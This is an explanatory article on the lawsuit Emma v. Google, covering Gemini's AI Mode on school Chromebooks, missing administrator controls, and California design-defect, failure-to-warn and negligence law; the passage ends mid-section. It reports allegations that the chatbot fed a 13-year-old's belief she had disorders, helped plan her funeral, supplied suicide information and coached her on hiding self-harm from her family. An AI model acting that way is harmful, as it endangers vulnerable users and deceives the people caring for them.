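# Emma v. Google: the legal claims over Gemini on a school Chromebook

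## The technology and the kinds of legal claim involved

In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old North Carolina girl, called Emma in the court papers, sued Google in California. They allege that an AI feature of Google Search, which she used on her school Chromebook, drew her into a mental health crisis and helped her plan her suicide, which her father prevented.

### Gemini, the Gemini app, AI Mode and AI Overviews

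Gemini is Google's name for a family of AI models, the trained software that writes answers to typed questions. It is also the name of a chatbot app that runs on those models and competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The lawsuit concerns the models but not the app. Emma's school had blocked both the Gemini app and ChatGPT, according to *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), an AFP news agency report carried by The New Indian Express. She could still open Google Search, which has its own AI.

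Some of that AI appears without anyone asking for it. Google shows AI Overviews, short AI-written summaries above the ordinary links, whenever its systems determine that one would help. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes them as a core feature of Search that users cannot turn off, though anyone can click a "Web" filter after searching to see plain links.

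AI Mode is a chatbot-like page inside Search, where the user types a question, reads the reply and types another. According to Google's instructions for the feature, the software splits each question into subtopics, searches the web for all of them at once and writes up the results with links. Google's custom version of Gemini writes the replies. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a risk assessment by an American organisation that rates technology for children, notes that an AI Overview responds to each search afresh, while AI Mode carries forward the earlier messages of a session. This makes AI Mode much closer to ChatGPT than to a search engine as most parents would picture one.

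Emma's lawyers say that she never went looking for a chatbot. EdTech Law Center, one of the two firms acting for her, writes on its case page, *Emma v. Google* (2026), that it "just showed up" in Search one day. This partly matches how the product worked. Overviews appeared unasked, and Google put an AI Mode button on the search page, but a user normally had to click to begin a conversation. Common Sense Media found in mid-2026 that attaching a photo or file to a search also opened AI Mode. In May 2026, Google added an "Ask Anything" box under every Overview that leads straight into AI Mode, but this was two months after Emma's crisis and so too late to have affected her.

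The model behind the button also changed, although students would have opened the same page as before. On 17 December 2025, Google announced that a new model, Gemini 3 Flash, would become AI Mode's default worldwide. The lawyers say Emma began using AI Mode heavily that month. The family's allegation that Google rushed out an unsafe model concerns the release of Gemini 3 Flash.

### What a school could switch off

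A school account is a Google account that a school creates and manages for a student. It falls under the terms of Google Workspace for Education, Google's software package for schools. In a guide for guardians, Google says that school administrators can turn individual services, including Search, on or off for these accounts. They do this in a control panel called the Admin console.

Google also restricted some services by age. Its rules for administrators as of 13 March 2026, four days before Emma's crisis came to light, treated every user in a primary or secondary school as under 18 unless an administrator marked the account otherwise. Students under 18 could not comment on YouTube videos, use Google Pay or access Search Labs, where Google tests experimental search features. SafeSearch, a filter for explicit material, was on by default. AI Overviews remained available to these students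 in some countries. The rules did not mention AI Mode.

Google (2025) told school administrators in a quick-start guide that they could easily turn the Gemini app on and off in the Admin console and give it only to certain groups. If a school turned it on, students under 18 got a more restricted version with stricter content filters, Neowin reported. Google limited the AI tools inside Classroom, its software for setting and collecting schoolwork, to users marked as 18 or older, according to its *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*.

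AI Mode had no such switch. A school administrator complained about this on Google's own forum in *Feature Request*, an undated post that was up by mid-March 2026. The administrator, whose school had asked for a block on AI Mode, had already blocked the Gemini app, but Google's support staff confirmed that the console had no control for AI Mode. A forum member replied that the only option left was to block web addresses on the network or in the browser, which might disrupt ordinary searching.

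Browser settings removed AI Mode only partially. In December 2025 Google added AI Mode to the address bar and new tab page in Chrome on Mac and Windows, and gave administrators two policies for removing it. In a January forum thread, *Removing completely the Use AI mode from Google search widget*, YakovVoloch (2026) described applying both policies and still seeing AI Mode on the google.com page. A community manager replied that the policies were working as intended and pointed to the Workspace settings, without naming one that would remove the button.

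An administrator who turned off the Search service would have disconnected a student's searches from the student's account, but probably left the AI features available. Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, as it stood in July 2026, says that people whose Search service is off still get AI Overviews, much as if they had signed out. According to Google's April 2026 instructions for AI Mode, these users lose their search history, but a user without search history can still open AI Mode. Both documents postdate Emma's crisis, so they are good but not conclusive evidence of how the setting worked that winter.

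eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* pointed out in July 2026 that Google does not document SafeSearch as a way to disable generated answers.

A school with a capable web filter, and a staff member who knew how, could probably have blocked AI Mode and kept the rest of Search. Google's *Allow or block access to websites* explains how administrators can give Chrome a list of web addresses to block, and a separate web filter can do the same for a whole network. Broadcom, which makes such filters, published a rule in *Edge SWG policy to block AI Mode search* that blocks any Google search address containing the short code for AI Mode. Common Sense Media's statement that schools had no ability to turn off Search's AI is therefore right about Google's own controls but slightly too strong when other companies' filters are included. Google can argue that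 the school had a way to protect Emma. Her parents can answer that Google had given schools an easy switch for one chatbot but not for the other.

The age rules for AI Mode are harder to establish, partly because Google used the name for both the ordinary feature and a Search Labs experiment with extra capabilities. Google's *"AI Mode" in Search Labs* limits the experiment to people aged 13 or over with a personal account, and expressly excludes school accounts. For the ordinary feature, Google's instructions of April 2026 give no minimum age and restrict only certain extras to adults, such as advanced image generation and answers that draw on a user's past activity. Common Sense Media's testers opened AI Mode on an account set up for an 11-year-old, but it was a personal account under parental supervision, not a school account.

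It is also unclear when students first got access. The Next Web reported that Google opened AI Mode to everyone at once in 2025, including education accounts. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Workspace accounts in the United States didn't get it until July of that year. Either date is well before December. Google's help pages from that spring don't make clear whether it meant 13-year-olds on school accounts to have AI Mode, and the family's lawyers will presumably ask Google's staff about this under oath.

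Google now keeps Search and the Gemini tools off for school students until an administrator turns them on, and a school that refuses the AI also loses Search, as ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) reported.

### Strict liability and negligence

Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, a legal news report, classes the case as a product liability suit, which people bring when a product they used has injured them. The family alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligence, fraudulent concealment (deliberately hiding a fact that one had a duty to disclose), infliction of emotional distress, and breach of a California statute on companion chatbots. Much of the argument depends on the difference between negligence and strict product liability. To prove negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable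 care. Under strict product liability, the injured person must show that the product was defective, but need not show that the maker was careless.

Suppose the handle of a family's electric kettle snaps and boiling water scalds a child. An air bubble inside the plastic had weakened the handle, and no test available to the factory could have found it. The manufacturer bought good materials and checked every batch. The parents would lose a negligence claim, because the manufacturer did everything a careful manufacturer would do. They could still win a strict liability claim, however careful the manufacturer was, because the kettle had a defect when it left the factory and the defect caused the burn.

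A negligence claim can also succeed where a strict product liability claim fails. If the handle had come loose a year earlier and a repairman had glued it back on badly, strict product liability generally would not apply to him, because he sold a service and not a product. The parents would have to prove that he did the job carelessly, and they would if the glue job was bad enough.

A company that runs a chatbot can argue that it provides a service rather than a product, or that the chatbot's answers are speech. If a judge agrees, the strict liability claims may fail while the negligence claims survive.

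The kettle example also makes the distinction look clearer than it will be in Emma's case. The air bubble was a fault in one kettle, but Emma's parents object to a design that was the same for every student who opened AI Mode. To call a design defective, a court usually has to consider what a safer one would have looked like and what it would have cost, which is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care. The family still wouldn't have to prove what Google's staff knew or how carefully they worked, at least on the design claim.

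On either ground, the parents must prove that the defect or the carelessness contributed substantially to the harm, not just that the harm happened while Emma was using AI Mode.

### The stages of a civil case

A civil case begins with a complaint, the plaintiffs' written account of what happened and why the defendant is legally responsible. At this stage, no one has tested its claims. Most of what the public knows so far about Emma's conversations comes from the complaint and the lawyers who wrote it.

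The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss or, in California's state courts, the equivalent, a demurrer. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would make the defendant legally liable. If the judge denies the motion, the claim goes ahead. The judge has not weighed any evidence at this point, although news reports sometimes present the ruling as a finding against the company. If the judge grants the motion, the claim fails as a matter of law, but the plaintiff is often allowed to rewrite it and try again. This ruling also does not decide whether the alleged events happened.

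In July 2026, a federal court ruled for Google in a privacy suit, *Thele v. Google*, based on the allegations alone. The plaintiffs complained that Google had switched Gemini on by default in its email, chat and video services, and that Gemini "could have" gleaned sensitive information from their messages. The court held that this did not amount to the concrete harm needed to sue in federal court. According to the law blog Inside Class Actions, the court reasoned that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool actually did. Emma's parents are better placed on this point because they describe an injury to a particular child and quote from her chats.

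Claims that survive go on to discovery, the exchange of evidence. Each side must hand over relevant documents and answer written questions, and lawyers question witnesses under oath. In this case, the family could demand Google's internal safety tests, and Google could demand Emma's medical and school records. A judge who orders a company to produce documents has decided only that the documents may be relevant.

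After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge looks at the evidence and grants the request only if the two sides have no real dispute about any fact that matters. Google won such a ruling in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Cooley (*Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action*, 2026). Users had sued because Google ended the free version of its Google Apps package in 2022. Judge P. Casey Pitts found that the contract allowed this and that it was not unfair under California law. The suit had lasted four years without reaching a jury. Summary judgment for the defendant ends a claim as firmly as a verdict would. A refusal means only that a reasonable jury could decide either way.

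At trial the jury, or sometimes a judge alone, decides what happened. The plaintiffs must show that their account is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal cases. A verdict settles the facts only between these parties. It does not establish that chatbots in general are defective products, and another jury could disagree on similar evidence.

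Many suits settle before a court decides them. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several suits by families of teenagers, according to AFP. A settlement usually leaves open both what happened and what the law requires. Rules that bind other courts come from appeals, where judges review the legal reasoning and mostly do not revisit the facts. Other judges may follow or ignore a trial judge's ruling, even a much-quoted one.

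## Emma v. Google: what the family alleges and how the suit began

### The parties and the filing date

The plaintiff is a seventh grader from Charlotte, North Carolina, who appears in the court papers as Emma Doe. Her parents use the names John and Jane Doe, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026). The defendants are Google LLC and its parent company, Alphabet Inc. The case, number 26CV507724, began in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California, where Google has its headquarters.

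Two law firms represent the family. Julie Liddell, Andrew Liddell and Beth Huddleston are from EdTech Law Center, which Julie Liddell founded and which specialises in holding education technology companies liable for harm to students. Omar Qureshi and Will Horowitz are from Qureshi Law, a Los Angeles trial firm that represents children and families. EdTech Law Center's case page also invites other parents whose children have been harmed through a school computer to get in touch. Much of what the public knows about the case comes from the lawyers' press release, which is advocacy. But courts can penalise lawyers who file allegations with no factual basis, so the specific dates and quotations in the release probably have some basis in fact.

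Sources differ on when the suit was filed. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), a website's summary of the complaint, gives the date as Monday, 2 November, and AFP and the New York Times also give Monday. In a press release on Wednesday, 4 November, the lawyers said they were filing "today", and Daily Pioneer's *Google faces lawsuits from parents of 13-year-old* repeats that date.

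Monday, 2 November, is the safer date to give for the filing. The lawyers' date of 4 November may come from the federal court, because the file name of their copy of the complaint includes that date and the kind of label that federal courts put on an attachment to the first document in a case. Law360 reported that the suit moved to federal court on a Wednesday. If that was 4 November, the case spent two days in state court. None of the eight claims seems to depend on which date is right.

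### What the family alleges happened

According to her family, Emma was a happy girl until the winter of 2025. She earned straight As, played music, raced competitively and belonged to the Girl Scouts, and she had no history of mental illness. Her lawyers have reason to stress this, because good health in November would make it harder for Google to point to another cause for what followed.

Emma allegedly came across Google's AI during an ordinary search, but the lawyers' press release contains two slightly different accounts of how. In one passage, "Google's AI" appeared in response to a search without her asking for it. In another, Julie Liddell says that AI Mode itself showed up in the results. The first account fits AI Overviews, which Common Sense Media notes can appear on school-issued Chromebooks. The second fits less well with how AI Mode worked, since users normally had to click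 to reach it. Google's lawyers will probably ask how Emma got from AI Overviews to AI Mode.

Emma began using Gemini heavily in December 2025. She went on to exchange thousands of messages with it, many about anxiety, depression and suicide, according to a Bloomberg story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026).

In January and February the chats became more frequent, and Emma came to believe that she had several major psychological disorders and that suicide was her only way out. Her lawyers write that Gemini "diagnosed" her. The New York Times more cautiously reported the allegation that she grew convinced of the disorders after her interactions with AI Mode. The Times's wording could also describe a worried teenager who asked about symptoms, read accurate answers and drew her own conclusions, which would make the family's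 case much weaker than if Gemini had told her she was ill.

On 13 February Emma created a Google document titled "Funeral", and she returned to it over the next month. The family alleges that Gemini helped her with it by advising on a eulogy and suggesting songs and quotations. She also told Gemini "I am planning my own funeral", according to the New York Times. If the records confirm that message, Google can hardly argue that her intentions were too unclear for its software to detect.

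The family also alleges that Gemini's replies coached Emma on hiding her distress and self-harm from her parents, siblings and friends. This may prove the most damaging allegation. Google can argue that any library book or web page might have contained the same factual answer, but that defense is much harder to make for advice to a particular child on how to keep her parents from noticing.

By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month. The figure may include Gemini's replies, but even then, 2,000 a month would mean she wrote about 30 a day. The sessions ran late into the night and resumed when she woke up, so she evidently had the school's laptop at home. At one point she asked the AI how to stop what she called "my addiction of asking ai random questions".

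What Gemini told her about suicide itself is less clear. The lawyers write in their press release that Emma "sought information" about ways to end her life, which leaves open whether she got any. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, Gemini supplied information when she asked. The full chats would settle this, but they are not public.

The family alleges that Google suppresses student accounts' records of past conversations with its AI, so that neither schools nor parents can see what children have discussed. Owners of ordinary Google accounts can look up a complete record of their own past conversations. Emma's lawyers quote some of her messages, so at least part of her record has survived.

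### The alert of 17 March

On 17 March 2026 the school's monitoring software, made by an outside company rather than Google, flagged the "Funeral" document and sent a crisis alert. Emma's mother, who was away from home that evening, logged into her daughter's school account and watched Emma write a suicide note in Google Docs, word by word. Emma's father intervened, and Emma survived. Her parents took her straight to an emergency psychiatric evaluation, and she now has weekly therapy. They say that until then they did not know she could use Google's AI, because her only access was through the Chromebook the school required.

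Accounts differ on who warned the parents. The New Indian Express, carrying AFP's report, says the school notified them, and the New York Times likewise describes a message from the school that Emma was in "imminent danger". The lawyers say the warning came from a former counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier and still received the alerts because someone had misconfigured the monitoring software.

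These versions can mostly be reconciled. The school's system sent the alert, someone who no longer worked there acted on it, and reporters may have shortened this to "the school". In Bot Mutiny's summary, the alert allowed school staff to intervene, which fits less well unless current staff also received it. The lawyers' version is the most detailed, and they had little reason to invent it, since it lets Google blame the school for sending the alert to someone who had left.

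The software flagged the document 32 days after Emma started it. The text may have become alarming only in March, or earlier alerts may have gone unread. The monitoring company's logs should show which happened.

According to the complaint, Google's products never issued an alert, although both the document and the conversations were on Google's services. The family can argue that an automatic warning was possible, because another company's software detected the danger from the document alone. Google can reply that schools buy monitoring software for this purpose, and that a search engine that reports children's questions to adults would create other problems. For example, a teenager might stop asking about abuse at home.

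### The eight claims

The family's accusations concern Google's business conduct as well as Emma's chats. They allege that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and co-founder Sergey Brin ordered staff to build Gemini into the company's products, and that both men knew Gemini 3 Flash was dangerous but rushed its release. They also accuse Google of using its "sprawling digital ecosystem" of school laptops and apps to spread Gemini through public schools, and of turning on AI features by default for some students without their parents' knowledge or permission.

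Google's position in schools gives this accusation some weight. *Штучний інтелект Google у американській школі спричинив кризу психічного здоров'я підлітка* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg story, cites figures from the research firm Futuresource Consulting showing that Google's operating system ran on 58% of the devices shipped to American schools in 2025, against 22% for Microsoft's. It also reports the lawyers' allegation that Google marketed inherently dangerous Chromebooks as safe and used its trusted position in education for commercial gain. A large market share does not make a product defective, but it is more relevant to the claim that Emma had no real choice about using Google's software.

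Bot Mutiny lists eight causes of action, the separate legal grounds on which the family asks the court to hold Google liable.

| Cause of action | What the family alleges |
|---|---|
| Strict liability: design defect | Google's AI had a design that made it unsafe for a student like Emma. |
| Strict liability: failure to warn | Google supplied the AI without adequate warning of its dangers. |
| Negligence: design | Google failed to take reasonable care when it designed the AI. |
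| Negligence: failure to warn | A reasonably careful company would have warned schools and parents. |
| Negligence: general | Google acted carelessly more broadly, including in how it rolled out Gemini to schools. |
| Fraudulent concealment | Google knew of the danger and deliberately hid it. |
| Negligent infliction of emotional distress | Google's carelessness caused Emma serious emotional harm. |
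| Breach of California's companion chatbot law | Google failed to meet the statute's safety requirements for chatbots of this kind. |

Four of the eight claims depend on whether Google took reasonable care. They include negligent infliction of emotional distress, which California courts treat as a form of negligence and not as a separate wrong. Lawyers often plead the same facts as several claims because a judge may dismiss some of them.

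The seventh claim is for negligent infliction of emotional distress. The lawyers' press release leaves out the word "negligent", so readers could mistake the claim for one of intentional infliction, which is much harder to prove. An intentional claim would require the family to show outrageous conduct, and that Google either meant to cause distress or recklessly disregarded the risk.

### Google's response and the lawyers' reply

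Google spokesperson Jose Castaneda told AFP that the company was reviewing the claims and took the matter very seriously. In a statement to Bloomberg, Castaneda said that Google had worked with medical professionals and academics on features that help young people find support. Castaneda also said that Search has for years shown crisis hotline details to people who may be having a mental health emergency, and that Google built the same protections into Search's AI features. According to AFP, Google also says that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass those safeguards.

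Andrew Liddell replied that Emma "was able to keep going back over and over and over again", and that whatever safeguards Google thought it had were "obviously insufficient".

The two sides are partly addressing different issues. Google's statement describes the product in general, and Castaneda did not say whether Emma saw a hotline number, how often, or what Gemini wrote next. It is quite possible that the software showed her the number many times and continued the conversation each time, in which case both Castaneda and Liddell would be right. The family also complains that nobody told an adult, and a hotline notice reaches only the child, who may ignore it.

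Liddell's argument also has a gap. Emma kept coming back, which shows that the safeguards didn't stop her, but not that a reasonable safeguard would have. A court will want to know what Google should have done instead, such as ending the conversation, locking the feature for her account or alerting the school.

Outside court, Liddell has gone further, telling AFP that schools should switch off Search altogether until Google either removes AI Mode from it or makes sure that every student is always safe when using AI. No company could meet the second condition if "always" is taken literally, so in practice he is demanding that Google take AI Mode out of school searches. Google has so far refused to let schools turn off only the AI because, an executive told the New York Times, "search and AI are deeply integrated". The executive said this in the week of the lawsuit, as Google announced that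 it would disable its AI tools for schools by default. Google was probably preparing that change well before Emma's parents filed, rather than reacting to their suit, because it affects software that millions of students use.

### Is it the first case of its kind?

AFP called the suit the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI integrations on Chromebooks. The New York Times more cautiously called it "likely the first" to claim that Google hastily built AI features into the apps on school Chromebooks and failed to tell parents about the risks. Daily Pioneer's version is narrower than AFP's in that it covers only the AI tools in Search.

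*Emma v. Google* follows earlier suits over harm from chatbots. Fortune (2026) described *Gavalas*, which a family filed in federal court in San Jose in March, as the first suit of its kind to target Gemini. Parents had also previously sued Google over a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) recounts that Megan Garcia's suit against Google and Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to fictional characters, was the first in a series that also included cases in Colorado, New York and Texas.

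In September 2025, lawyers sued over the death of Juliana Peralta, who was 13, like Emma, alleging that Character.AI had designed and marketed a predatory chatbot "with Google's help" (Social Media Victims Law Center, *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025*, 2025). Emma's parents are suing over Google's own product, whereas the families in the Character.AI suits had to argue that Google shared the blame for another company's chatbot.

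Families had sued Google over school Chromebooks before. A 2025 suit, the subject of SAN's *How a lawsuit against Google could impact tech giants and school districts*, concerned a student's access to pornography on a school-issued machine. The family argued that Google's "internet-first design" made its products dangerous for all students, and that Google wrongly left schools and parents to make them safe, according to the news report *Class action*. Emma's parents make a similar argument about AI. The earlier complaint also quoted Gemini's answer about the safety of unrestricted internet access as evidence of what Google understood.

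Gemini's presence in schools had also come up in court as a privacy matter. In April 2025 a group of parents filed a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position, over what *Google Accused Of Secretly Harvesting Student School Data* (Atkins, 2025) called the secret collection of "massive" amounts of information about schoolchildren. In its account of that suit, heise's *Secret browser monitoring of schoolchildren?* lists Gemini among the Google services that pupils allegedly have to use. Those parents object that Google gathers too much information about students, while Emma's parents object that it did not act on what her messages revealed. Google could meet both complaints by keeping AI Mode away from students, but could not easily do so by monitoring them more closely.

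The combination seems to be new, since no earlier publicly known suit appears to have sought to hold Google liable for a psychological injury to a student from AI built into its school products. AFP's wording is acceptable if "AI integrations" means features inside Google's own software and the word "known" is kept. "Likely the first" is the better description, because thousands of state and local courts operate in the United States, many suits get no press coverage, and families sometimes settle before filing.

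Soon after Emma's case began, parents from eight states filed a class action against Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas, on 1 December 2026. *Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems* (Mion, 2026) reports that they want Gemini removed from Google's classroom products. They are seeking no financial damages, according to *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (Tribune Chronicle, 2026). They are asking the court to change what Google supplies to schools in future, while Emma's parents have to prove what Google did to her.

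## The claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence

Six of the eight claims are ordinary injury claims: two for strict product liability, three for negligence and one for emotional distress. The family wants money and an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, according to *谷歌遭家长起诉* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The complaint relies on California law. If a judge applied North Carolina law instead, the two strict liability claims would fail, because that state does not recognise strict liability for products.

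### California's two tests for a defective design

An injured person in California can prove a design defect in two ways, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) and refined in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. According to the notes in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a model jury instruction, plaintiffs can rely on both tests, and a product can pass one and fail the other.

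The judge first decides whether the jury may use the consumer-expectations test. In *Soule* the court reserved it for cases where people know from everyday experience what minimum safety to expect. Drivers know without an engineer's help that a car should not explode while idling at a stoplight. But they don't know how a wheel should behave in a particular collision, so in such a case the jury has to weigh the design's risks against its benefits. The test can still apply to a complicated product that fails in a way anyone would recognise as unsafe.

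This choice matters to Google because a company cannot answer the consumer-expectations test with expert evidence about its product's benefits. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions* explains that trial judges make the choice case by case and that appeal courts largely defer to them. Even a wrong jury instruction does not automatically overturn the verdict.

Under the risk-benefit test, jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. Emma's family would have to show that she was harmed while using AI Mode in a foreseeable way, and that its design, or the lack of a safety device, caused the harm. Unusually, Google would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. If the evidence on that point were evenly balanced, Google would lose.

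### A worked example: AI Mode with no switch and no alert

The family could argue that the design was defective because Google put AI Mode on the search page that students use for school, gave administrators no separate switch for it, and built nothing to alert an adult when a child wrote repeatedly about suicide.

The consumer-expectations test is poorly suited to a claim based on the absence of a switch, because few parents have heard of the Admin console and most people do not expect a search engine to contact an adult. Google could also argue that ordinary people had not yet learned what to expect of AI Mode, which had been open to the public for less than a year at the time of Emma's crisis. The parents' own shock would prove little, since jurors consider what a hypothetical reasonable consumer would expect, not what the person suing expected.

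The family would have a stronger claim if it focused on the chatbot's replies. A jury would not need an expert to tell it that no reasonable parent expects a search page on a school laptop to coach a 13-year-old on hiding self-harm from her family. If the chats show what the complaint alleges, this is the easiest defect to explain. But it also brings the family closest to the question Google most wants to argue, which is whether a chatbot's words can be a product defect at all.

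School administrators might count as consumers too. When a product has a specialised group of users, the Judicial Council's notes allow experts to testify about what those users expect. An administrator could say that schools expected a block on the Gemini app to keep Gemini away from students. Google's lawyers would then call administrators who knew the block was incomplete, such as the one who wrote *Feature Request* because it did not cover AI Mode.

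The risk-benefit test suits the missing switch much better. The possible harm is a child's death. Nobody outside Google knows how likely that is, because it depends on how many students confide in AI Mode and how many of them get worse. Google holds most of the records that would show this and would bear the burden of proof, so missing figures would hurt Google's case more than the family's.

A jury would be comparing AI Mode as it was with a version that schools could turn off. AI Mode does have benefits, even for Emma, who at first mostly asked it about schoolwork, according to 凤凰网's account of the complaint. But schools that wanted those benefits could have kept them all by leaving the feature on, so it is hard to name a benefit that any student got from the school's inability to turn it off.

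The family does not strictly have to propose a safer design, but a jury will want to hear one.

| Safer design | How it might have helped Emma | What Google could say against it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate switch for AI Mode | Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, so it would probably have used the switch. | Google has woven AI into Search, and schools could already use web filters. |
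| AI Mode off by default for students | She would have had access only if an adult chose to give it. | Students at schools that never changed the setting would lose a study aid. |
| Ending or locking conversations after repeated messages about suicide | It would have cut off the months of exchanges. | A child in crisis might feel rejected, or turn to a worse website. |
| An alert to school staff | An adult might have stepped in weeks before 17 March. | False alarms, loss of privacy, and children who stop asking for help. |
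| Chat records that schools and parents can read | Her parents could have seen what she was writing, if they had known to look. | Some children need to ask questions in private, including about their parents. |

Google has a switch for the Gemini app and age rules for school accounts, so it can hardly claim that it was technically unable to restrict a feature by age or by school.

Google's better argument is the one its executive gave in November, that AI and Search are too deeply integrated to separate. That may be true of AI Overviews, which appear among the ordinary results, but it is much less convincing for AI Mode, which opens as a separate page and could be blocked by a third-party web filter with a single rule.

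Google can also point to those filters and other workarounds. The most drastic was to block Google.com. Amanda Bickerstaff of AI for Education mocked that option to The Next Web: "What are you going to say? That kids can't search the web?" A jury would probably see the workarounds as a reason to put some of the blame on the school, rather than as proof that Google's design was sound.

An alert system would be harder to defend as an obvious improvement. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 students, 20 might be in real danger in a given month. A detector that caught 18 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other students would send about 118 alerts, about 100 of them false. Staff would have to check on six or seven students for each one they found in danger. Many schools would accept that, and some already pay for monitoring software that works this way, but it takes up staff time and reduces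 students' privacy. Google's alerts might also have gone to the same departed counsellor as the monitoring software's alerts.

The switch is therefore the family's strongest proposal for a safer design. It is cheap, schools that want Gemini can keep it, and Google had built such a switch for a very similar product.

### Later changes to the product, and Google's answer on design

Google has since changed what it offers. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) describes the off-by-default setting that Google announced for schools in November as an "on/off" switch for AI. Google also said it would direct Gemini users to a hotline when a conversation suggested a possible crisis, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*.

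The family would like to show a jury the new switch, but the move to federal court may make that harder. Federal rules bar plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove that the earlier design was defective, so that companies are not discouraged from making them. California's state courts apply a similar bar to negligence claims but, since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), not to strict liability claims. Even in federal court, the family could use the change to prove that a precaution was feasible, if Google disputed it. The November switch would only partly help them do so, because it turns off Search along with the AI. It shows that Google could have kept AI Mode off by default, but not that it could have separated AI Mode from Search.

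Google may also argue that Emma misused the product. Misuse defeats a strict liability claim completely only if it was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the injury. A complete defense looks hopeless here, since Google says it built crisis features into Search because people in distress use it, and so it plainly foresaw such use. A jury could still reduce the damages if it thought others shared the fault.

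Google's best answer is the one it gave in *Gavalas*, the suit over an adult user's suicide. It told the court in May 2026 that the claims were framed as complaints about design but were about what the chatbot wrote, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports the related argument that a chatbot's constantly changing replies are not suited to product liability claims. Applied to Emma, the argument would be that a missing switch can cause harm only through what the chatbot writes.

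This is a serious answer to the claim about coaching. It is weaker against the claim about the off switch, because a jury could decide that schools needed a way to turn AI Mode off without ruling on whether any particular sentence was defective. The family would still have to use the chats to prove that AI Mode harmed her.

### Failure to warn

A well-designed product can still be defective if it comes without a warning its users need. California's strict liability rule for failure to warn comes from *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case in which the state Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for failing to warn of a danger that nobody could have known about at the time. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) therefore limits the claim to risks that the maker knew of, or could have known of from generally accepted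 scientific knowledge, when it supplied the product.

To prove negligent failure to warn, the family must show that Google knew or had reason to know of the danger, had no reason to think users would recognise it, and failed to take reasonable care to warn them. The state Supreme Court restated these requirements in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), in an opinion by Justice Groban.

The two versions overlap a good deal, since both depend on what people knew. They can have different outcomes when a company had a sensible reason for not warning. For example, if Google's own tests in late 2025 had suggested that AI Mode handled distressed teenagers well, while accepted outside research showed that long chatbot conversations could make them worse, a jury might find that Google's staff acted reasonably in trusting their own tests. The negligence claim would then fail, but the strict claim could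 still succeed because the risk was knowable and Google did not warn of it.

There is some evidence that the risk was knowable when Emma began using AI Mode heavily. By December 2025, families had already sued Google and Character.AI over teenagers' deaths. Those suits contained allegations, not accepted science, but Google could hardly claim that nobody had raised the possibility. Google's hotline features show that it knew people in crisis used Search, but not that it knew a conversation with its software could deepen the crisis.

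The parties could dispute the date used to decide which scientific knowledge counts. A kettle leaves the factory once, but Google supplies AI Mode every time a student opens it and can add a warning overnight. The family can therefore argue that anything scientists had learned by March 2026 should count, at least for the last weeks of Emma's use. Google would prefer the date on which it released the feature or the model.

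It is harder for the family to establish what the warning should have said and who should have received it. A notice that AI can make mistakes would not have helped Emma. A blunter warning inside AI Mode that long conversations about suicide could make her feel worse would at least have addressed the danger. But she had already asked the AI how to stop what she called her addiction to it, which suggests that she saw a problem and could not act on it. An on-screen warning would also not have reached her parents, who did not know she had access.

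A direct message to Emma's parents might have worked, because they could have asked her about it or kept the laptop out of her bedroom at night. Google could reply that the school, not Google, dealt with families. Whether warning a school is enough is a separate question, but the school was the recipient most likely to have changed what happened, since it had already decided to block two chatbots. If Google had told the school that AI Mode was live on student accounts, that the block on the Gemini app did not cover it, and that extended chats could harm a child in distress, the school would probably have looked for a way to block AI Mode, or at least told parents.

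An alert about Emma's messages would differ from a product warning because it would report one child's behaviour, whereas a warning describes a product's risks before harm occurs. The family's objection to the missing alert therefore belongs with the claims about design and general negligence.

Google's best answer is that no warning would have made a difference. The AI Mode button was on the search page where any administrator could see it, and some had. If staff at Emma's school knew about it and left it alone, a notice from Google would have added little to what they knew. Courts are also wary of people who say, after an injury, that they would have heeded a warning. In *Gilead* the court noted that, for warnings about prescription drugs, it had rejected a test based on what the individual patient would have done, because hindsight biases the answer. Emma's parents have better evidence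 than most on this point, because the school blocked the Gemini app before the lawsuit. They now need testimony from the school's technology staff about what the staff knew that winter.

### What each negligence claim adds

The family makes three separate negligence claims, and they are not equally useful.

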